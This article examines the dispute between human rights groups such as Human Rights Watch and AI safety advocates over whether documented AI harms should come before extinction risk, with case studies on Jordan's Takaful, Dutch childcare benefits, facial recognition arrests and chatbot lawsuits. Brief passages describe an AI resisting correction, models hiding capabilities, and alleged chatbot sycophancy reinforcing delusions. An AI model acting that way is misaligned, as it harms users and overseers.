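# Human Rights Watch and other skeptics on putting known AI harms before speculative future risks

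## What Human Rights Watch said, and the dispute it entered

Human Rights Watch is an international organization that investigates abuses and presses governments and companies to end them. Since 2023, members of its staff, along with many AI ethics researchers and civil society groups, have argued that the harms AI already causes should take priority over scenarios such as human extinction. People who work on those scenarios reply that some dangers need attention before anyone can document them. Others think there is no need to choose. The parties disagree about whether concern for future risks detracts from work on present harms, whether the behavior people fear from AI systems is still speculative, and how much evidence is needed to prioritize a danger.

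A known, or documented, harm is damage to identifiable people that investigators, courts, regulators or researchers have traced to an AI system in use. A speculative risk is a possible harm that nobody has yet observed in full. "Speculative" is the skeptics' term, and whether it is fair is part of the dispute, because it can mean either "not yet observed" or "made up".

Philosophers use "existential risk" to cover any permanent collapse of civilization as well as human extinction. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the argument over AI is mostly about extinction, and that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They describe two routes to the worst outcome. In the first, people misuse AI, for instance to build a biological weapon, or cause a disaster by accident. The second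 starts with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Specifying exactly what one wants from a machine is hard, and almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running and gather resources, so it may resist correction. If it has by then become a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than people in nearly every field, it may succeed. The result would be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down systems that act against their interests.

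Two loose communities work on these concerns. Researchers and advocates in AI ethics focus mainly on bias, surveillance, labor, privacy and accountability in systems already in use, while those in AI safety focus mainly on misalignment, dangerous capabilities and catastrophe. Critics often tie the safety community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) is a typical example. The description fits some people in AI safety better than others, and the two communities overlap. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has written on the ethics of language models, and the head of Google's center for responsible AI both signed the best-known warning about extinction.

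### From the pause letter to RightsCon

The public argument of 2023 began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22. The institute is a nonprofit whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others had signed by the end of the month, and the count on the institute's site later passed 31,000, but no leading laboratory paused.

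The letter was only partly a warning about runaway machines. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but they also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. They wanted legal liability for harm caused by AI and watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real. The first footnote lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, directly before the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the critique, would soon be among the most prominent critics of extinction talk.

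None of this satisfied the AI ethics side. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, an early reply, accepted that misinformation, effects on labor and safety were all risks, but objected to how the letter presented them. In early May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered on May 15 that people should notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had been warning of AI's present risks for many years.

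Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single 22-word sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept it short to attract signatures from experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He told the New York Times that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people signed at the start. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun of Meta for work on neural networks. LeCun did not sign. Press coverage focused on the executives, but Brauner and Chan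 (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, counted more than 100 professors of AI among the signatories.

Read literally, the sentence compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, and doesn't rank it against harms such as a biased hiring tool. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers called it crucial to address the negative effects people already feel, and asked for foresight about more advanced systems as well. So they did not ask anyone to stop working on present harms. Critics could fairly attack the sentence's emphasis, though, since far more people will have read it than the press release.

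Six days after the statement, the advocacy group Access Now opened RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, in San José, Costa Rica. RightsCon's *Community Updates* gives the attendance for June 5 to 8 as over 8,300, in person and online. Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that AI dominated the debate, with dozens of panels and speakers on its harms and on proposals to regulate it. During the same week, talks in the European Parliament broke down over rules for police use of facial recognition. Participants were hearing about extinction while laws of this sort were still undecided. Context's *President of Signal Foundation calls for ‘meaningful’ AI regulation* reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had complained just before the conference that the doomsday predictions overshadowed existing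 harms.

### What Kaltheuner told MIT Technology Review

Tate Ryan-Mosley, who wrote a newsletter on technology and politics for MIT Technology Review, followed several RightsCon sessions and was surprised at how little the discussion resembled the warnings from Silicon Valley. In *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, published in the magazine on June 12, Ryan-Mosley (2023) reported that Gebru had dismissed existential risk as a diversion, and then turned to Frederike Kaltheuner, the technology and human rights director at Human Rights Watch. Kaltheuner was the first person to hold that post, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group she later joined, and she had edited a book on pseudoscience and hype in AI.

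Kaltheuner's comments take up only a few sentences of the article. Ryan-Mosley paraphrases her as suggesting that people base their thinking on AI's known risks instead of speculating about what might come. Kaltheuner also feared that companies would use chatbots in settings such as mental health therapy, and spoke of "absolutely reckless use cases". She asked about humanity's future, "Whose extinction? Extinction of the entire human race?" She said "I find it a bit cynical" because historically marginalized people were already suffering harm.

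Kaltheuner's complaint was a moral one about whose danger counts. A warning on behalf of the whole species sounds hollow to her when particular groups are already being hurt and get less of a hearing. She did not argue that extinction is impossible or even unlikely, and accepting or rejecting her complaint does not commit anyone to a view on whether that risk is real. Her worry about therapy chatbots was itself a forecast, though it started from faults that people had already seen in the technology. She seems to have been separating dangers that have a track record from those that don't, rather than present dangers from future ones.

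Later summaries overstate how firm her position was. Swoboda and colleagues say she advocates a focus on misinformation, biased data and outputs, and the erosion of privacy. Those three items are in the article, but Ryan-Mosley lists them in her own voice. Swoboda and colleagues do say that they are reconstructing a line of argument and don't claim to interpret any one critic exactly. The version that now circulates most widely goes further and says Human Rights Watch urged *scientists* to concentrate on known risks. The article contains no such advice. Ryan-Mosley's phrase is "grounding ourselves", which could mean journalists, officials or anyone else who talks about AI.

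The often repeated summary therefore rests only on one official's remarks to one reporter, not on a formal Human Rights Watch policy on research. The remarks still deserve some weight because Kaltheuner ran the organization's work on technology and spoke under her title. Thin sourcing is common on this side of the debate. Swoboda and colleagues observe that critics of the extinction warnings have made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and seldom in academic papers.

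### What the organization published in its own name

Human Rights Watch's own publications from 2023 are better evidence of its view. In *Pandora's Box*, an interview it published that May, Anna Bacciarelli, a program manager in its technology division, said generative AI largely extended concerns the organization had worked on for five years: surveillance, discrimination, and a lack of accountability when things go wrong. She wanted companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means identifying, preventing and answering for the harm their business does to people's rights. Because she did not trust companies to regulate themselves, she also wanted lawmakers to make the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights legally binding.

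Bacciarelli wanted companies to show that they had found and reduced the risks to human rights "in advance of the release of any product", and she urged developers and regulators to ask how a system could be misused and what could go wrong even with good intentions. Human Rights Watch therefore did not hold that a harm must happen before anyone may act on it. Bacciarelli did not mention extinction or say what researchers should study.

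In July the organization joined 149 other groups in a statement to the negotiators of the European Union's AI Act. Human Rights Watch's *EU Trilogues* (2023) called for bans on abusive uses such as discriminatory surveillance and for assessments of the effect on fundamental rights before deployment. In October it joined 86 groups in a letter to the US Congress, which had begun holding expert forums on AI. "The risks posed by AI are not theoretical," the groups wrote in Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023), listing harms from hiring software to wrongful arrests. They asked legislators to focus on these harms in future hearings and laws, and to draw on the communities that suffer them. The word "theoretical" seems to allude to the extinction debate, but the letter does not mention that debate, and its advice is about legislation.

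Other organizations responded directly to the extinction warning. In *Global* (2023), published in June, Amnesty International found a "brutal double irony" in the May statement because the signatories included the heads of the companies building the technology, and those companies had the power to make sure it did no harm. The Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch later set out its position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives while capable models already need governing.

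### Two forerunners

The complaint is older than ChatGPT. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, explained in an interview why he did nothing to prevent AI from turning evil. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes his full answer. He compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, which might be serious hundreds of years from now, with people dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He was more concerned about machines displacing workers. The comparison holds if dangerous AI is centuries away and nobody can do useful work on it yet, and Ng believed both. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated it a year later in a shorter form, about *worrying* over killer robots, and added that he didn't object to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one.

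After helping to organize four White House workshops on AI, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that the field had a "blind spot" (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They wrote that hospitals, courts and police forces were already using AI systems, but researchers had no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects on people. They proposed "social-systems analysis", the study of a system together with the institutions and history around it. One of their examples was a program that predicted complications from pneumonia and wrongly advised doctors to send asthma patients home. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they hardly appeared in the records the program learned from. Finding the cause required looking at hospital practice as well as the code.

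The summary of Crawford and Calo's article states that fears about AI's future "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". This is an early form of the distraction argument, the claim that discussing existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. The article gives much better evidence for the blind spot than for the distraction. Crawford and Calo give no figures for what researchers were working on, and they remark that even the many researchers who reject the idea of a runaway superintelligence favor putting barely tested systems into social institutions. If researchers who didn't share the fear had the same blind spot, the fear can hardly have been its main cause.

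### Three claims that sound alike

"Focus on known harms" can be advice to scientists, lawmakers or the public. Crawford and Calo addressed researchers and the bodies that fund them. The October letter to Congress addressed lawmakers, as did the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), in which civil society participants at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November urged governments to prioritize regulating "well-established harms". Kaltheuner's "Whose extinction?" comes closest to advising the public on what to worry about.

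The three claims are easy to confuse, but a person can hold one without the others. Someone might want legislators to deal with facial recognition first, because its victims are known and a court could apply the law immediately, and also want a good number of scientists to study loss of control, because that research may take years. Ng declined to work on the distant danger himself but did not mind if others did. Each claim also needs its own evidence. Whether researchers should change subject depends on what early work can achieve and who can do it. The claim about lawmakers depends on their limited time and political will, and the claim about the public depends on its limited attention. People usually attribute the claim about scientists to Human Rights Watch, but its own 2023 publications make the claim about lawmakers.

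## The human rights case for starting from documented harms

Human Rights Watch and its allies make a coherent case that lawmakers should start from documented harms, but they usually spread it across investigations, open letters and policy papers.

A documented harm has a victim whom an investigator can name, and usually a company or government agency that built the system or chose to use it and already has legal duties. Nobody needs a new theory of AI to say that a state may not refuse people benefits arbitrarily, or that the police may not jail a man because a computer confused his face with someone else's. If a company or agency breaks its duties, a court or regulator can order a remedy. In South Africa, a think tank and a campaign called #PayTheGrants challenged the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant introduced in 2020. The High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional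 and invalid, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed, so the case remains unresolved more than six years after the grant began.

The argument also concerns who gets hurt. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that the risks are especially acute for groups that are already minoritised. One of its examples is the profiling of prisoners in ways that fall disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic people. Human rights groups treat this as a reason in itself to prioritise such harms, because equality is one of the rights at stake and the people affected have little power to draw attention to them. Progress on documented harms can also be easier to measure. If a ministry changes its benefits formula, researchers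 can count how many eligible families it still misses, but nobody can make a comparable count for work meant to prevent extinction.

The argument can succeed even if future disasters are likely, but only if a firm duty to a known person outranks a large but uncertain stake. Someone who ranks problems by expected damage will not accept that. The middle steps are also weaker in practice than they sound. The Joint Committee on Human Rights described British law on AI as patchy and confused, and complained that large developers can pass liability on to the often weaker organizations that deploy their systems. Victims may have to establish who is responsible before they can use any of the advantages they are supposed to have.

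### Due diligence, and rights instead of risk scores

Companies' duties come mainly from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuse by businesses, businesses must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. The principles are not a treaty, so Bacciarelli wanted lawmakers to make them binding.

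The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to carry out human rights due diligence. A company assesses the actual and potential effects of its business on people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its response worked, and tells the public what it did. A firm selling software that ranks benefit claimants would have to ask beforehand which households the ranking is likely to miss. It would then change or withdraw the product, count the wrongful refusals that remained, and publish the results. Unlike ordinary corporate risk management, which focuses on harm to the company, this process focuses on harm to the claimants.

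Under the principles, a company that cannot address every effect at once should start with the most severe ones and those that could not be remedied later. Severity depends on how grave the effect is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can reverse it. Extinction would rank highest on all three. The principles also cover potential effects, so someone worried about losing control of AI could cite them with some justification. The preference for known harms must therefore rest mainly on a judgment about which dangers have enough evidence behind them to count as potential effects.

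Access Now, the group behind RightsCon, wants AI law to start from rights. It argued for this in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021), while the European Commission was preparing the AI Act. A risk-based law sorts uses of AI into tiers and attaches more duties to the higher ones. Access Now objected that rights are not negotiable, and that a company has to respect them whatever tier its product falls into. A tier is a guess about a whole category of uses, and it does little to help a person whom a supposedly low-risk system has wronged.

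Access Now's later essay, *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, criticizes the finished Act for failing to ban the most dangerous uses and for exempting police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. It also connects the dispute over risk scores with the dispute over extinction. It argues that organizations close to effective altruism take a "radically utilitarian approach" that is at odds with human rights and draws public attention to speculative risks. The connection makes sense because a method that adds up harms and benefits across everyone, including future people, can in principle justify neglecting a small group today, and rights exist partly to forbid that. But Access Now also dismisses "science fiction risks that will never materialize" and gives no argument for this prediction.

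Rights lawyers also weigh harms against benefits when they judge whether an interference with privacy is proportionate. Under the usual test, an interference is lawful only if it is proportionate and necessary, has a basis in clear law, and pursues a legitimate aim. The party that interferes with someone's privacy must justify doing so, whereas under a tiered law a company may generally go ahead unless legislators have listed its use as dangerous.

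### Two benefits systems

Human Rights Watch published *Automated Neglect*, its fullest investigation of an algorithm, on June 13, 2023, the day after Kaltheuner's remarks. The report is about Takaful, a cash assistance program in Jordan that the World Bank helped finance. Researchers held 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with people or families who had applied to the program. They also read World Bank loan documents and posts in two Facebook groups, and put their findings to the Bank and to the National Aid Fund, the Jordanian agency that runs Takaful.

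The agency first removes applicants who fail basic conditions, such as Jordanian citizenship and an income below the poverty line. It then estimates each remaining household's income and wealth from 57 indicators, ranks them from least poor to poorest, and pays the poorest until the program's places are filled. Payments ranged from 40 to 136 dinars a month, or $56 to $192. The agency would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights, but it explained enough of them for Human Rights Watch to identify flaws in the formula.

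An old car counts against a family, even in a village where people need one to fetch water. "The car destroyed us," said one woman, whose family received payments in 2021 and lost them the next year. High electricity use counts as a sign of wealth, although poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. Nearly everyone who discussed their usage with researchers reported 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, against a national median of 300. Only Jordanian members count toward household size, so a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children is treated as a family of one.

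The application form also introduced errors. Several people said it would not accept expenses higher than their income, though the agency said it allowed a gap of about 20 percent. People who lived on credit and help from relatives therefore could not report their finances accurately. A father of two who earned 250 dinars a month had bills of 460 and had to misstate them. If applicants overstated their income instead, the formula used that figure whenever it was higher than the formula's own estimate, and the family dropped in the ranking.

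The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective programs against poverty in Jordan. The agency stressed that no single indicator excludes anyone, apart from newer cars and larger businesses. Neither reply refutes the report's examples. The report is weaker on scale, because without the formula's weights the researchers could not calculate how many poor families it wrongly refused, and applicants could only guess why they had failed. Even a perfect ranking would have turned most applicants away, because more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022. Human Rights Watch therefore called for benefits for everyone in broad groups, such as children and older people, rather than a better algorithm. One consultancy expected these benefits to cost under 1 percent of national income in the first year.

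Takaful is also simple technology, a weighted formula that a spreadsheet could run. Many of the known harms of AI come from automating ordinary administration, which may surprise readers who think of AI as chatbots.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved something closer to modern AI. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back. An early estimate was that about 26,000 families were affected, and later estimates were higher. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and the official who reviewed a high-scoring case received no explanation of the score.

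It took several investigations to uncover this. The national ombudsman criticized the tax authority in 2017, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story. The Dutch data protection authority examined the records and found that the tax authority still held data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people in 2018. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory data processing. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each.

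The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is among the best-documented AI harms, but the risk-profiling model caused only part of the damage. The model helped decide whom officials would inspect. A rule, which the courts upheld until 2019, ruined families by making parents repay their entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, if they could not prove a small part of their childcare costs. With a fairer model, the rule would still have ruined families, though the harm would have been spread more evenly. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that Amnesty now wants governments to prohibit such profiling, a more drastic remedy than repairing the model.

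### Arrests after a facial recognition match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry frame of security video to his old driver's license photo. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked Williams out of a set of photos. The police held him for about 30 hours before it became clear they had the wrong man. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid $300,000 and agreed that officers may no longer arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a photo lineup that follows directly from one.

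The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches. Its reporters obtained detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without other evidence tying those people to the crime. In most of the eight cases, a basic check, such as of an alibi or a tattoo, would have cleared the suspect. Nearly all eight suspects were Black. That is consistent with tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which compared 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The differences varied widely between algorithms, and the best had little or none.

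Eight is a tiny number beside the millions of arrests that American police make each year. It is certainly an undercount, because officers often do not disclose that software led them to a suspect, and a defendant who never learns of the match cannot contest it. Nobody knows the true total, but the remedy worked without an estimate of it. One man with a lawyer changed the rules for a whole city's police, which clearly illustrates the human rights argument.

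### Chatbots and people in distress

The fourth case is roughly what Kaltheuner predicted when she worried about therapy chatbots, except that many people began to confide in general-purpose chatbots that nobody had sold to them as therapists. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without the chats, no investigator could have connected her death with an AI system.

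In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide had already sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that some concerned delusions in people with no earlier mental illness. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, says a San Francisco court joined one of its cases with similar ones in February 2026. On October 14, 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI. They accuse it of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Newsroom America's *Eight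 States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits.

A lawsuit does not by itself document a harm, because a complaint gives only one side's account. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight state suits share the same counsel and long identical passages, so they are not eight separate investigations. OpenAI disputes that it caused Raine's death, arguing in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Even if both claims are true, the chatbot could still have made matters worse, but showing that is much harder than showing that Robert Williams was not the thief.

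The best-known figures come from OpenAI itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimates that in a given week about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15 percent, with some overlap, may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the first two shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

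The figures cover people in distress who use ChatGPT, and do not show how many of them it harmed or helped. Some would have been suicidal anyway, and a fair comparison would need similar people who did not use a chatbot. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the totals, and that it has to accept some false alarms when detecting them.

The same document includes test results that may matter more for the human rights argument. In more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the version of GPT-5 released that August behaved as OpenAI wanted 77 percent of the time, and the updated version did so 91 percent of the time. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the results don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. Still, they show that developers could measure and reduce a fault within months once they looked for it, which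 is what people who make the human rights argument mean by work that can be checked. However, OpenAI defined good behavior and graded most of the results itself, and the outside clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of responses.

### What documentation misses

All four cases show a bias in the method. Investigators find harms that leave a paper trail and have a plaintiff, such as a refused application or an arrest warrant. They miss a slow decline in what people can believe online, which has neither. Documentation also comes late. The Dutch parents waited for more than a decade, and the families suing OpenAI have already lost someone. If lawmakers acted only on documented harms, they would always act after people had been hurt, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

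Human rights groups have a good answer to part of this, because they do not wait for harm to occur. British officials plan to start using AI in 2027 to estimate the age of young asylum seekers. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) demands that the government scrap the plan now, because the Home Office's own tests showed that the technology performed worse on some groups, notably Africans. The system has not yet harmed anyone. The evidence is a measured error rate and long experience of what happens to children whom officials treat as adults. Due diligence works in the same way. But it depends on knowing what error to test for, so it is strong on new instances of familiar harms and much less useful for kinds of failure that have never happened.

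Amnesty International avoids the delay in another way, by treating how companies build AI systems as the violation. In May 2026 it released the briefing "Unlawful by Design", also circulated as *Violations in the Shell* (2026). Amnesty used published research, press investigations and company documents to assess the tools of OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stability AI against international human rights law. It concluded that training on data scraped in bulk from the web without consent, including personal data, invades privacy on a scale that cannot be proportionate. On this view, the harm was complete when the companies collected the data, whatever the chatbot later does. Amnesty's press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*, calls on states to prohibit standalone generative AI built in this way. The briefing would extend the ban to systems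 with a record of discrimination and require human rights assessments before deployment.

Taken literally, this measure would remove most of the leading chatbots from the market. OpenAI replied that it excludes sources that gather large amounts of personal data and trains its models not to reveal private information. Amnesty did not verify these claims. Its briefing names few individual victims, and some of its charges are about what might happen, such as chatbots shaping people's thoughts without their noticing. Amnesty therefore asks for the most drastic measure in this section while relying less on documented damage than Human Rights Watch did in Jordan. Human Rights Watch has also produced more specific evidence about scraping. In 2024 one of its researchers found links to photos of 170 Brazilian children in LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators, after checking less than 0.0001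 percent of its 5.85 billion entries. The dataset's managers confirmed the finding and promised to remove the photos.

The *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* of November 2023 argues that acting on today's problems is "the critical groundwork" for risks that may come later, because a society without institutions to handle current problems will have none to handle future ones. Its signatories, about a dozen organizations and researchers who had attended the British summit, pointed to a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security. They asked for independent testing at every stage, legal liability, regulators with the power to punish, and policy research free of industry influence. They also warned that companies must not be left to assess themselves. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the communique, but Human Rights Watch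 and Amnesty did not.

That signature suggests the groundwork argument has some appeal on both sides, and the argument is convincing for testing and inspection powers. A regulator that can demand access to a model because it discriminates can also demand access because it might help someone make a weapon. Liability carries over less well, since it deters a company only if someone is left to sue it and the company can pay. The institutions may also transfer without much of the expertise, since an inspector trained to find bias in hiring software would need quite different skills to judge whether a model is hiding what it can do.

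Human Rights Watch has mostly kept to the kind of work it did in Jordan. Its report *The Gig Trap* (2025) examined seven companies, including Uber and Amazon Flex, that use algorithms to assign jobs, set pay and dismiss workers in the United States. From a survey of 127 workers in Texas, it estimated median earnings of $5.12 an hour after expenses, including tips, well below the federal minimum wage. The organization's work on military AI looks further ahead. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) deals with software that helps choose targets, and *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) continues the organization's long campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch does not oppose AI as such, and its *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) explains how it used AI in its own investigation in Brazil.

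Human Rights Watch's executive director has gone further and warned about AI in the hands of autocratic governments. The warning accompanied a February 2026 annual report in which the organization said that President Trump was turning the United States into an authoritarian state and that democracy worldwide was at its lowest point in four decades (The Jakarta Post, 2026). The warning is a large forecast, but it concerns what governments do with new means of control, a subject on which Human Rights Watch has decades of case files, and it does not depend on a machine having aims of its own.

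## The argument that extinction talk serves the AI industry

The case for addressing documented harms first does not depend on the motives of people who warn of extinction. Many critics also argue that these warnings help the companies that build AI, and they usually make several claims together. They say that talk of extinction advertises AI as immensely powerful. They also say it presents the companies as the only people who can control the technology, which helps them obtain favorable rules. Finally, they say it treats software as acting on its own, which draws attention away from the people who built and sold it. Each claim needs different evidence, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

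Timnit Gebru made this argument at RightsCon in June 2023. She had co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when a paper warning of bias in AI led to her departure, according to Fortune (2023). She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). "Ascribing agency to a tool is a mistake, and that is a diversion tactic," she told the audience, according to Ryan-Mosley. She added that the people who talked that way had "poured billions of dollars into these companies". She also mocked Geoffrey Hinton for comparing GPT-4 to a butterfly a few months before he called AI an existential risk.

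### Fear as advertising

A company that warns its product might end humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily capable. A machine that could outwit all of humanity could presumably also do routine work such as processing insurance claims.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made this charge in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, days after the pause letter appeared. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which in their view lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text and to trust what ChatGPT tells them. On this account, the hype flatters the companies and also does some harm to users.

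In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, described how the hype reaches regulators. They argued that companies publish "junk science" about their own products, which "AI doomers" then cite to focus the world's attention on rogue machines. Their examples included a 155-page Microsoft Research paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. They pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could test the second claim because the company would not describe the data. This is a good objection to the evidence, whatever OpenAI's motives.

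The same article called language models "enormous Magic 8 Balls" with no ability to reason, a claim that has not held up, since leading models now solve problems that nobody had solved before. Bender and Hanna took their case against hype to a wider public in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*, and have kept to it since. In May 2026, their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) covered a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. One panelist, the AI researcher David Krueger, said that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna rejected this outright, yet AI does write most of the code at those companies. Krueger's forecast of superintelligence within about five years is much more open to doubt, but someone who treats every statement about capability as marketing will have trouble distinguishing the forecast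 from the claim about code.

It is also unclear whether the warnings benefit AI companies commercially. The critics offer no figures for customers or investment that the warnings brought in. Investors may like to hear that a technology is world-changing, but the warnings also reach voters, juries and insurers, who may react less favorably. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability" in Washington. Even if the warnings do raise a company's value, that would not show that its product is weaker or safer than the company says.

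### Companies as guardians

In regulatory capture, an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Extinction talk could contribute to this. Officials who believe that AI is uniquely dangerous, and that only a few laboratories understand it, will ask those laboratories what to do. The laboratories can then recommend tests and licenses that they can afford and startups can't. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made roughly this point in 2023, arguing, according to IAPP's *Op-ed*, that the specter of an all-powerful AI benefits only the leading developers.

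A company can sincerely see itself as a guardian. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it matters a great deal who the developers are, and a careful company has a reason to stay at the front. It also has a commercial reason, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason motivates it.

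Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, made the capture argument at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Before the event, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had warned that "humanity could lose control of AI completely" (Myers West and Kak, *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*). Kak told the government leaders and executives at the summit that they were treating ever larger models as inevitable. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and proprietary data, which a handful of companies control, so a policy that assumes models must keep growing entrenches those companies. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak welcomed the momentum toward independent testing but called the companies' voluntary agreement fragile. She asked why a developer would change a product in ways that cut its profits, and what would happen to the systems already on sale.

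Kak also described herself as "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". That claim can be checked against the guest list, which makes it more useful evidence than a guess about motives. Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who co-founded AI Now, belongs to the same school of thought. She has long argued that AI companies' power comes from the data and computing resources they have gathered.

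The pause letter fits the capture argument less well. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, another "Stochastic Parrots" author, said the letter asserted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation. But a pause would have hurt OpenAI and perhaps helped Elon Musk, who started a rival company that year. AI companies do not all have the same interests here, and a rule that helps one may hurt another.

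### Software as the culprit

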